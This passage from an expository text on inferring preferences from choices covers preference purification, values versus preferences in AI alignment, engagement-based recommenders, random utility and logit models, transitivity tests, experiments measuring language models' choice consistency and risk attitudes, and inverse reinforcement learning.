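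Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker turned this idea into a statistical method in 2001. They imagine a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about hypothetical treatments. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers to estimate how the patient distorts probabilities and how much more heavily he weighs losses than gains. She then replaces both estimates with the values that expected utility theory requires, and chooses the treatment that the corrected model ranks highest.

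Suppose a treatment has an equal chance of adding three healthy years or taking away two, and the patient's answers give losses twice the weight of gains. The fitted model values the treatment at ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 × 2 = −0.5, so he would refuse it. The corrected model weights losses and gains equally and values it at ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = 0.5, so the doctor goes ahead. Whether she has respected his preferences depends on whether his extra dread of losing years was a bias or something he cared about, and the fitting procedure assumes an answer without testing it.

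Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that the whole approach makes this kind of assumption, because it treats a human being as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. In this picture, the inner agent has consistent preferences, the shell distorts them when the person chooses, and the economist's job is to recover them. Psychologists can explain the distortions, but nobody has explained how the inner agent arrives at its preferences or found a mental process that would produce consistent ones.

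They don't deny that people make mistakes. Households often fail to choose the cheapest energy tariff when several companies sell exactly the same energy, and it is reasonable to assume they would rather pay less. But for most framing effects, no similar assumption identifies which choice is the mistake. In a 1990 experiment, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what price they would sell it, and asked other students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or cash, yet the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. It is hard to think of a good reason for the difference, but that doesn't establish whether the sellers' valuation was too high or the choosers' too low.

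Infante and colleagues test whether better reasoning would remove such effects by imagining SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control. He knows exactly what the apple would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If there were a correct formula for combining health and enjoyment into one total, he could calculate it, but neither economics nor psychology gives a reason to think there is one. He may conclude that neither snack is better overall. He still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, as Joe does, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it, so his choices can also depend on the display.

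If a rational agent must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent a preference between apple and cake and stick to it. Joe would not already have had that preference in any sense.

Hausman replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent. If Joe worries about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can infer from these ordinary facts about him that he would rather have the fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer in *‘On the Econ within’* that regret also depends on the frame. In front of the mirror, Joe thinks about his waist and regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, he may regret having brought only enough money for fruit. He cares about his health, about small pleasures, and about not being too strictly bound by his resolutions, and he weighs these differently in different places. Asking him which of these moods represents his true self won't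 help if his answer also depends on where he is.

This reply works for the Joe they describe, but other cases may differ from his. Someone who regrets smoking at home, at work and on holiday, and enjoys it only for the first minute, gives much better evidence that smoking is a mistake for them. An observer can check how widely the regret holds.

A better reply to the original objection is that purified preferences could be the ones Joe *would* have if he were rational, given the desires and commitments he has now. They need not already exist in his head. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, thinks this is the more plausible way to understand purification, but argues that it still fails for people whose attitudes are vague, because expected utility theory requires them to adopt precise preferences without specifying which ones.

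Her example is someone choosing a flat who cares about size, commute and closeness to nature. Flat C is small, with a medium commute, near nature. Flat D is medium-sized, with a short commute, far from nature. Flat E is large, with a long commute, at a medium distance from nature. The renter prefers D to C, E to D, and C to E, and in each case the flat she prefers is better on two of the three features. Reversing any one of these preferences would remove the cycle. E is best if the renter reverses her preference for C over E, D is best if she reverses E over D, and C is best if she reverses D over C. Her desires may not determine how much extra commuting she would accept to be closer to nature, in which case all three corrections are equally faithful to her and a planner who picks one has made the decision for her.

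Thoma notes that Bernheim and Rangel avoid this fallacy because they allow options to remain unranked. Purification is therefore well justified when someone can identify the missing fact or the failed calculation, as with the energy tariffs. But when the frame changes how a person weighs things she cares about, there may be no underlying preference to recover.

### Reasons behind the ranking

The answers so far try to improve the ranking. In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", Amartya Sen objects that a ranking is the wrong way to represent what people care about, because it combines motives that differ in important ways, such as sympathy and commitment. If you act to stop someone being tortured because knowing about it makes you feel ill, your motive is sympathy, and success makes you feel better. If knowing about it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you act because you think it is wrong,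 your motive is commitment. Commitment can lead you to knowingly choose an option that is worse for you than another available one.

Sen illustrates this with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. The first complains that this is unfair. The second asks which one he would have taken, and the first says the small one, of course. The second replies that he has no reason to complain, since he has the small one.

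The first boy wanted the large apple, but he would have taken the small one out of fairness, because he cares about how people share things. A simple reading of revealed preference leaves this out and implies that the second boy is right, since the first boy received what he would have chosen. An economist can redescribe the options, as with the polite guest, to separate "taking the small apple" from "being left with it". This works, but only because the economist already knows about the boy's commitment to fairness, which his choice of apple wouldn't have revealed.

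A person's situation can hide her reasons as well. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, describes Janet, who takes a miserable job because it is the only way she can feed her children. Her choice reveals that she prefers the job to unemployment. It may also express a value she holds, taking responsibility for her family, or it may only show how few options she had. Edelman would ask what she was looking for when she found the job. If she was looking for ways to take responsibility, we would expect her to have considered many, including some that weren't jobs, whereas a search for any wage at all would have been narrower.

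For Edelman, a value is a way of directing attention that a person regards as part of a good life and not just as a means to some result. To identify one, he proposes asking whether the person would gladly hand the task to a clone. A driver would happily let a clone watch the road for her, but someone who values being honest with her friends would want to do that herself. The test is clever, but it relies on people being able to describe their own minds, and Edelman doesn't report a trial of it in his 2021 draft.

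Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, apply this kind of criticism to AI alignment, the project of making AI systems act reliably in accordance with people's values. They identify four theses behind most work in the field, which they call preferentist:

1. People approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
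2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

Much of their case against the first thesis concerns the relation between preferences and values. They hold that people construct preferences from reasons and values when they have to choose, and that the utility function leaves this process out. Some values may also be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. If a woman choosing between careers in medicine and music has no common scale for the two, any utility function fitted to her choice will still put them on one. People also reason with concepts such as "honest" and "cruel", which both describe and judge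 an act. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, explains that the description matters because it gives a reason for the judgement, which a bare ranking does not.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI assistant should follow the standards appropriate to its role, as a good human assistant would, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. They describe the paper as a broad review and research agenda rather than a decisive argument for any one thesis.

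A preferentist can reply that economists already count duty as part of a preference, so Bonnie's commitment to her promise is part of hers and shows in how much she was willing to give up to babysit. Choices also force people to trade one value against another, which talking about values does not. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) observe in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* that people may say relationships matter more to them than income and then take the higher-paying job. Edelman criticizes revealed preference but concedes that it is hard to replace as a source of information. It is detailed, it covers every part of life, and people who are not eloquent or introspective can supply it as easily as anyone else.

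If the standard is something other than preferences, the preferentist can also ask who decides. When a person's choices don't settle what she values, somebody has to interpret them, and the interpreter may favour his own values. Negotiating the standard doesn't remove this problem, because people bring their preferences to the negotiation.

This defence shows that preferences can include values and that choices are good evidence of how people trade them off, but not that an observer can identify the values from the preferences. Two people may both take the small apple, one out of fairness and the other because he isn't hungry. The difference will show only in other choices, such as how they share a bill. To find the reason, an observer has to watch them make many kinds of choice or ask them.

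### What people click on and what they want to see

Recommender systems, the programs that select which posts or videos a user sees next, apply these ideas on a very large scale. Many rank items by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time, in effect treating engagement as revealed preference.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan analyse what can go wrong. In their model, each user has two systems for making decisions. One is impulsive and responds to the immediate appeal of the next item. The other is reflective, so it thinks ahead and values what the user gets from the time spent. The platform wants to give users what the reflective system values, but it observes only engagement.

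A simplified version with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose the first video in a session is worth 6 to the reflective system and each later one is worth −1 because it wastes time. After each video, impulse makes the user watch another with probability *p*, so the user watches *p*/(1 − *p*) extra videos on average.

| Probability of watching another | Average videos per session | Net value to the reflective system |
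|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −3 |

As the platform makes its videos harder to stop watching, sessions grow from two videos to five while the user gets less out of them. At ten videos, the user's reflective system prefers not to open the app, so she quits. A platform that measured only viewing time would have seen steady improvement until she left. Kleinberg and colleagues show that more engagement can also mean happier users, if it comes from better content, so the platform can't tell from session length alone whether its videos have become better or just harder to stop watching.

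The model assumes, however, that the reflective system has a consistent utility function, which makes that system much like the inner rational agent. Infante and colleagues object to this use of two-system theories. They argue that even if slow, reflective thinking is a distinct process, it may have evolved to support the fast one, and nothing guarantees that it has coherent preferences of its own. The model shows how engagement could mislead a platform, but not whether real users have a reflective ranking that the platform should serve instead.

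Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues recruited about 800 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). They compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm showed each user with the most recent posts from the accounts that user followed. They also asked the users about individual posts, including whether they wanted to see similar ones.

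Of the political posts that the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the algorithm's political posts, but they slightly preferred its selection across posts of all kinds. So it was mainly for political posts that engagement was a poor guide to what users said they wanted.

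If the feed and the survey are treated as two frames, Bernheim and Rangel's approach would keep the comparisons on which a user's clicks and survey answers agree and leave the rest unranked. This avoids claiming more than the choices support, but the feed's designer still has to decide which post to show first. A designer who believes in purification would count the angry clicks as lapses of self-control and the survey answers as the user's real preferences. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by those answers, the feed contained less anger and hostility, but they warn that it might also reinforce echo chambers, in which people mostly see views they already hold.

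That result makes it hard to regard the survey answers as purified. A user may reply to an infuriating post on impulse, and may also say in the survey that she doesn't want to see posts from the other side because they are unpleasant to read. The designer can't learn from either the reply or the survey answer whether she values understanding people she disagrees with. If she does, she might want a few of those posts in her feed, as long as they are there to inform her and not to keep her scrolling. To find out, the designer would have to ask her what she wants the feed for.

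## Modelling choices that vary at random

Someone who chooses between the same two gambles twice, a few minutes apart, will often choose differently the second time, even when they are presented the same way. A consistency test counts this as a contradiction. We can instead assume that the person has a stable preference and that something random affects each choice. How often she picks an option may then show how strongly she prefers it.

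### Utility plus noise

A random utility model splits the utility of each option into a fixed part *v* and a random part *ε*, called noise, which changes from one choice to the next:

*U*(*x*) = *v*(*x*) + *ε*(*x*).

The agent takes the option with the highest total of fixed utility and random noise. If a guest's fixed utility is 3 for tea and 2 for coffee, she takes tea unless the noise favours coffee by more than 1. The noise may stand for her mood, a lapse of attention, or anything else the observer left out of the model.

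The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a version in 1927 in which the noise follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If the noise in each option is independent and has standard deviation *σ*, the probability of taking tea over coffee is

Φ((*v*(tea) − *v*(coffee)) / (*σ*√2)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The √2 is there because both drinks have noise.

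The logit choice rule, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 and the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, is easier to use with long menus. The probability of choosing *x* is

*P*(*x*) = exp(*v*(*x*)/*s*) / Σ exp(*v*(*y*)/*s*),

where the sum covers every option *y* on the menu and *s* is the scale of the noise. McFadden showed that this rule follows if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. To see why, imagine that each option has an alarm clock that could ring at any moment, at an average rate of exp(*v*/*s*) times an hour. The chance that tea's clock rings first is its rate divided by the total rate of all the clocks, which is the logit formula. Adding Gumbel noise and taking the highest total is mathematically equivalent to taking the option whose clock rings first.

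With two options, only the gap between their utilities matters. If the gap is one noise unit (*s*), the agent picks the better option with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or 73%. A gap of two units gives 88% and a gap of three gives 95%. In Thurstone's version, a gap of one standard deviation gives 76%. The two curves are so similar that researchers can rarely tell from choices which one is right.

Suppose the guest takes tea over coffee 73% of the time and coffee over water 88% of the time. Under the logit rule, tea is one unit above coffee and coffee is two units above water. Tea is therefore three units above water, and the guest should take it over water 95% of the time, which the observer can check. The observer also learns how far apart the drinks are, which previously required gambles. If the guest had taken tea over coffee every time, the observer would know only that the gap was large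 compared with the noise.

### Weak preferences and careless choices

The choice rate depends only on the ratio of the utility gap to the noise scale. A guest with a gap of 1 and a noise scale of 1 takes tea 73% of the time, and so does a guest with a gap of 5 and a noise scale of 5. The first hardly minds which drink she gets but chooses carefully, while the second much prefers tea but pays little attention. An observer who sees only their choices between tea and coffee can't distinguish the two guests, however many choices they make.

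Adding more drinks doesn't help, because multiplying all the utilities and the noise by 5 leaves every choice rate unchanged. If the noise is the same for both questions, an observer can still compare one person's utility gaps and say that the gap between coffee and water is twice the gap between tea and coffee. But the noise may differ if one question is harder or comes at the end of a long session. Raising the stakes wouldn't distinguish between the two guests either, since higher stakes can both widen the gap and make people more careful.

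A group's choice rates also don't show how much of the variation is between people and how much is in what each person chooses. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) distinguishes the two. If 73% of a café's customers order tea, every customer may slightly prefer tea and order it 73% of the time, or 73% may always order tea and the rest never do. The café would have to record the same customers' orders on several visits to find out.

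### The red bus and the blue bus

Under the logit rule, the odds between two options are

*P*(*x*)/*P*(*y*) = exp((*v*(*x*) − *v*(*y*))/*s*).

The sum over the menu cancels out, so no third option can affect these odds. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Luce started from it to derive the rule.

The logit rule fails when two options are close substitutes. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The logit rule requires her odds between the car and the red bus to stay even, and the blue bus is as good as the red one, so the rule predicts that she will take each of the three a third of the time. More plausibly, she would still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. Gerard Debreu raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's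 book, using recordings of music instead of buses.

The prediction is wrong because the logit rule gives each option independent noise. If rain makes the commuter favour the bus one morning, it makes both buses more attractive by the same amount. A random utility model with noise shared between the buses gives the plausible answer, so the example counts against the logit rule but not against random utility models in general.

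### When some random utility model fits

Noise that can be shared between options in any way allows many patterns of choice, but it can't explain everything. The general test uses quantities called Block-Marschak polynomials. For an option *a* on a menu *A*, *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) gives the formula

BM(*a*, *A*) = Σ (−1)^|*B* \ *A*| *P*(*a* from *B*),

where the sum covers every menu *B* that contains all of *A*, and |*B* \ *A*| is the number of options that *B* adds. If the agent draws a ranking at random each time she chooses, this is the probability that *a* beats everything else in *A* and loses to everything outside it.

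If *a* is the car and *A* is the menu of car and red bus, the formula gives the rate at which the commuter drives when there are two options minus the rate when there are three. This difference is the probability that she ranks the blue bus above the car and the car above the red bus. It is ½ − ½ = 0, as expected when the buses are identical.

In a decoy experiment by Huber and colleagues, 44% of students chose a particular car from a set of two, and 66% chose it when the set also included a third car. In a random utility model, the first share minus the second is the probability that a student ranks the third car first and this car second. Here that probability would be −22%, which is impossible. So if the students in both conditions had the same mix of preferences, no random utility model fits the results, however the noise is distributed.

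Block and Marschak showed around 1960 that all of these quantities must be non-negative if a random utility model fits. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) credits Jean-Claude Falmagne with proving in 1978 that this is also sufficient. Falmagne's condition requires choice rates from every menu. *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) explains that McFadden and Marcel Richter found a condition in 1990 that also works for incomplete data. For any list of choices, the choice rates cannot add up to more than the largest number of those choices that a single ranking can produce. For example, a single ranking can produce at most two of the choices X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, so their rates cannot add up to more than 2.

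### When more risk-averse people seem to take more risks

Even a model that passes these tests can mislead an observer about what people prefer. In *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (a 2015 working paper, published in a journal in 2018), Apesteguia and Ballester found such a problem in the standard way of estimating risk aversion, which adds noise to the expected utility of each gamble. They compare a sure $5 with a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. They use a common utility function for money, *m*^(1−*ω*)/(1−*ω*), or the logarithm of *m* when *ω* = 1. A higher *ω* means more risk aversion, and anyone with *ω* above about 0.19 prefers the sure $5.

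A more risk-averse person should take the gamble less often. The table shows what the logit rule gives when the noise scale is 1.

| Risk aversion *ω* | Probability of taking the gamble |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 22% |
| 1.2 | 25% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 44% |

Above about 0.75, the probability rises again. As *ω* increases, this function brings the utilities of the two options closer together while the noise stays the same size, so a person who would hate to risk the $5 looks almost indifferent. This is the same scale confound, but here the utility formula shrinks the gap without the researcher intending it.

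If someone takes the gamble 25% of the time, an observer can't tell whether her *ω* is 0.5 or 1.2. The observer may also conclude that someone who takes it 40% of the time is less risk-averse than her, when that person could be more risk-averse. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this problem arises for every pair of gambles that risk aversion can order, unless one gamble is better for everyone.

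They add the noise to *ω* instead of to the utilities. The person's risk aversion then varies a little between choices, and she takes the gamble whenever *ω* falls below 0.19. The model therefore correctly predicts that people with a higher average *ω* take the gamble less often. They compared the two methods on data from 253 people. The estimated average *ω* was 0.66 with the standard method and 0.75 with the new one. Among the most risk-averse people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87, a larger difference, as the theory predicts. For patience, where a similar problem can arise, the two methods gave almost the same estimates.

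### Telling a cycle from a slip

Random variation also makes it harder to show that someone's preferences are intransitive. Suppose the guest ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, with a gap of one noise unit between each drink and the next. If the host offers her each pair once, under the logit rule she has about a one in eight chance of choosing in a cycle. A single cycle is therefore weak evidence that she has no ranking, and the host needs to repeat the questions.

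There are two common ways to define transitivity for choices that vary. Weak stochastic transitivity looks at majorities. If the agent chooses X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, she must choose X over Z at least half the time. The mixture model instead assumes that the agent has a transitive ranking whenever she chooses, but that the ranking may differ between choices. For up to five options, it requires

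*P*(X over Y) + *P*(Y over Z) − *P*(X over Z) ≤ 1

for every three options. This is the limit of 2 from McFadden and Richter's condition, written differently.

An agent can satisfy the mixture model without satisfying the majority condition. Suppose her moods have the same rankings as the three household members (XYZ, YZX and ZXY), and she spends a third of her time in each. Her majorities then form a cycle, as the household's votes did, even though her preferences are never cyclic in any one mood. The reverse can also happen. If she chooses X over Y and Y over Z 90% of the time each, and X over Z 60% of the time, her majorities all fit the ranking XYZ, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 is 1.2, more than the 1 that the mixture model allows.

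Random variation in choices matters for the best-known evidence that people's preferences are intransitive. In 1969, Amos Tversky offered people a series of gambles, each with a higher chance of winning but a slightly smaller prize than the last. Some people chose the bigger prize when two gambles had similar chances but the better chance when the difference was large, so their choices formed cycles. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reconsidered his data and those of more than 20 other studies. They argued that the studies had often used unsuitable definitions or statistics, and that clear evidence of intransitive preferences was hard to find.

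In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) put gambles of this kind to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Half were base models, trained only to continue text, and half had further training to hold conversations or follow instructions. They used five sets of five gambles, three of them from Tversky's study. In one set, the gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. They presented every pair within a set in both orders and six formats, and repeated each question with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices.

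They then calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two models, here a transitive model and one that allowed any choice rates. Of 600 Bayes factors, only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten of them against the mixture model. All 11 came from language models with the further training, including seven from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct.

Song and colleagues note that only 12% of all possible sets of choice rates for five options satisfy the majority condition, and only 5% satisfy the mixture model. But an agent with no preferences can easily satisfy both. The researchers combined the two orders of each pair, so a model that always picked the first gamble would appear to choose each gamble half the time, and choice rates of 50% pass both tests. The results show that cycles were rare in these models, but they don't establish that the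 models ranked the gambles.

### A language model's output rule as a logit model

A researcher can sometimes read the numbers that produce a language model's choice rates. The model gives a score, called a logit, to every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. The program that runs the model divides each score by a setting called the temperature, takes exponentials, and rescales the results into probabilities that add up to 1.

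In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026), Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster point out that a language model samples its next token by exactly the logit choice rule, with each token's score as its fixed utility and the temperature as the noise scale. An economist studying people has to estimate the utilities and the noise scale from choices. With a language model, the researcher sets the temperature and can read the scores directly if the developer has released the weights.

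Any list of positive probabilities fits the logit rule, because the logarithms of the probabilities can serve as utilities. A language model's choice probabilities for a single prompt therefore always fit the rule, even if the model has no stable preferences. Whether it has them depends on whether its scores for the same options agree across prompts.

The model computes the same scores each time it receives the same prompt, and the program adds the randomness afterwards. If a model picks A over B 73% of the time at temperature 1, halving the temperature raises this to 88% without changing the model. At temperature zero, the program always picks the token with the highest score. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) nevertheless fits a logit model to choices made at temperature zero. It treats the noise as differences between dilemmas that the fitted utilities leave out,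 since repeating a question would produce no variation.

### Six tests on twelve models

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between financial portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Seven had public weights, so the researchers read each answer's score directly. The other five were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For these, they mostly estimated each answer's probability by asking each question 20 to 50 times.

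The table shows the six tests, in which a score of 1 is perfect.

| Test | What a consistent chooser would do | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer only with the labels on offer | 0.758 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Pick A and B equally often when both describe the same portfolio | 0.000 (three models) | 0.836 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
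| Transitivity | Rank three portfolios without a cycle | 0.857 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Reach a 50–50 split at some point as one portfolio improves from worse than another to better | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a third, worse than both, joins the menu | 0.122 (Gemma 4 31B) | 0.920 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

The models did well whenever the answer depended on return and risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only one to score below 0.95 on transitivity. They did badly when something irrelevant had changed. On the test of irrelevant alternatives, a score of 0.5 means that adding the useless portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of three. Buchanan and Foster call the result on this test the weakest, but eleven of the twelve models scored lower on reflexivity, where nine scored below 0.1.

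They then fitted a utility function to the choices, equal to the expected return *μ* minus a penalty for risk:

*V* = *μ* − *β*(*μ*² + *σ*²),

where *σ* is the standard deviation and a higher *β* means more risk aversion. All twelve models were risk-averse, with estimates of *β* from about 0.003 to 0.011.

Finally, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen attitude to risk. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the utility gap for a target *β* and adjusted the model until the difference between its scores for A and B matched a multiple of that gap. The targets were 0.0001, which is close to ignoring risk, and 0.0045. On portfolio pairs left out of training, the estimates of *β* were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both are close to their targets, but the targets fall just outside the 95% intervals implied by the standard errors, contrary to what the paper claims.

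The trained models also scored at least 0.98 on reflexivity. This is less surprising given that the training directly penalised them for favouring a label, for changing their odds between two options when a third appeared, and for choosing in cycles. An earlier version of the training, which concentrated on the utility gaps, also produced the intended *β*, but those models scored only 0.59 and 0.36 on irrelevant alternatives, compared with 0.92 for the original model. They had learned a utility function for pairs of options but did not apply it to menus of three.

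### Whether a score for "A" is a utility for option A

To get from token scores to preferences between options, Buchanan and Foster assume that a token's score is a multiple of the utility of what it stands for, plus a constant that is the same for every token in the prompt. Taken literally, this assumption gives every token in the vocabulary a utility. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the labels, and it is hard to see what options those tokens represented.

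The reflexivity test shows that the assumption is also false for the labels. When A and B describe the same portfolio, any difference between their scores must come from the letter or its position. Researchers can remove much of this effect by swapping the labels. Suppose A scores 3 points more than B when A stands for portfolio X and B for portfolio Y, but only 1 point more after the portfolios swap labels. Label A is then worth 2 points more than label B, and X is worth 1 point more than Y. An observer who saw only the second layout would conclude that the model preferred Y.

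Buchanan and Foster corrected most of their results this way. They argue that the bias has no economic consequences in the reflexivity test, since the model ends up with the same portfolio whichever letter it picks. But their appendix shows that it matters elsewhere. They counted how often the seven models with public weights picked the same letter in both layouts. This happened for none of the pairs in which one portfolio was better on both return and risk, 14% of pairs that required trading return against risk, and 42% of pairs that the researchers had chosen to be about equally good. The label therefore had most influence where the choice was supposed to depend on the model's attitude to risk. Asking for reasoning first increased the estimated bias in all four models they tested this way.

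The corrected gap between two scores is a better candidate for a difference in utility. It always favoured a portfolio that was better on both return and risk, and it rarely produced cycles. Both results would be unlikely if the gap reflected only the labels. But the gap depended on the wording. With the original prompt, Llama 3.1 8B had a *β* of 0.0091, the second highest of the twelve models. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same choices in a more compact format, its *β* fell to 0.0002, the lowest of the seven models they retested. The first estimate implies that the model would choose a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation over one with an 18% return and a 45% standard deviation, and the second implies the opposite.

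## Inferring preferences with Bayes' rule

A random utility model starts from an agent's utilities and gives the probability of each choice. An observer usually knows the choices and wants to infer the utilities, which she can do with Bayes' rule. She lists the utility functions the agent might have and assigns each a prior probability. A choice rule, such as the logit rule, gives the likelihood of the recorded choices under each function. She then calculates the posterior, as the host did for tea and coffee. To predict the next choice, she averages the predictions of all the utility functions, weighting each by its posterior probability.

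Her list can also include hypotheses under which the agent has no preference. In an invented example, an agent chooses between A and B ten times, with A always listed first, and picks A eight times. If it prefers A by one noise unit, it picks A 73% of the time under the logit rule, and the likelihood of its choices, in the order it made them, is 0.73⁸ × 0.27² = 0.0059. If it ignores the options and picks whichever is listed first 80% of the time, the likelihood is 0.8⁸ × 0.2² = 0.0067.

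These numbers are so close that the choices hardly help to distinguish the two hypotheses. With even priors, the posterior is 0.47 for the preference and 0.53 for the position habit. But when B comes first, the probability of choosing A is 73% under the preference and 20% under the habit, so the average weighted by the posterior is 45%.

Now suppose the observer had listed A first in only five of the ten trials, and the agent picked A in all five of those and in three of the other five. The agent still picked A eight times, so the likelihood under the preference is still 0.0059. But it picked the first option only seven times, so the likelihood under the position habit falls to 0.8⁷ × 0.2³ = 0.0017. The evidence favours the preference by about 3.5 to 1.

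The agent may also have both a preference and a habit of favoring the option listed first. Suppose it prefers A by one noise unit, and whichever option is listed first gains another unit. It then picks A 88% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when A comes second.

| Hypothesis | Likelihood when A is always first | Likelihood when the order is balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A by one noise unit | 0.0059 | 0.0059 |
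| Picks the first option 80% of the time | 0.0067 | 0.0017 |
| Prefers A and favours the first position | 0.0051 | 0.0166 |

With a balanced order, the combined hypothesis fits almost three times as well as the preference alone. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses an observer supplies, so she would have missed this if she had left the combined hypothesis off her list.

The posterior also depends on the prior. Since most of the language models in Buchanan and Foster's tests strongly favoured one label, an observer testing a similar model might assign a prior of 0.9 to the position habit and 0.1 to the preference. After the balanced trials, the preference would have a posterior of only 0.28. She would need more trials to overcome that prior, which would be easy to run.

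### Choices that are steps in a plan

Many choices are steps towards something else. When a woman turns right at a corner, an observer who wants to know what she likes has to consider where the turn leads, because she probably doesn't care about the turn itself.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour of this kind. The observer describes the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. The reward function *R* gives each state a number. A discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of rewards that arrive later. A policy *π* specifies an action for every state, and the value of following it from state *s* is

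*V*(*s*) = *R*(*s*) + *γ* Σ *T*(*s*, *π*(*s*), *s*′) *V*(*s*′),

where the sum covers every state that could come next.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the rewards and searches for a good policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the reverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and characterised all the reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. A policy is optimal exactly when the agent could not gain in any state by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy.

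Suppose the woman at the corner can turn left into a café or turn right, walk down an empty street, and enter a restaurant. Her walk ends wherever she goes in. With a discount factor of 0.9, the café, one step away, is worth 0.9 times its reward, and the restaurant, two steps away, is worth 0.81 times its reward. If turning right is her best action, the restaurant's reward must be at least 1.11 times the café's. Because she accepted a delay to get to the restaurant, the observer learns a minimum ratio between the two rewards as well as their order.

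In a larger task, each alternative action in each state adds another inequality of this kind. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* compares these inequalities with Afriat's, which are also linear. But Afriat's theorem first tests whether any utility function fits the behaviour, whereas classical inverse reinforcement learning assumes the policy is optimal.

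A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities, since every policy is then equally good. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward function that makes the observed policy better than its nearest rival by the widest margin. This gives a single answer, but the preference for wide margins is the observer's assumption and isn't inferred from the behaviour.

### A posterior over reward functions

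Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep all the reward functions and give each a probability. (Some writers use the same name for a test of whether the *agent* updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.) They also allow the agent to make mistakes. Their likelihood for an action is

*P*(*a* in state *s*, given *R*) ∝ exp(*α* *Q*\*(*s*, *a*)),

where *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* now and acting optimally afterwards. This is the logit rule with *Q*\* as the utility. A higher *α* means that the observer has more confidence in the agent's ability to pick good actions.

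Suppose the observer considers only two reward functions for the woman at the corner. The first assigns 1 to the café and 2 to the restaurant, and the second reverses these values. If *α* is 2, she turns right with probability 0.81 under the first function and 0.12 under the second. If the observer initially considers the two functions equally likely, seeing her turn right raises the probability of the first from 0.5 to 0.87. Her walk down the empty street doesn't change these probabilities, because she had no alternative there.

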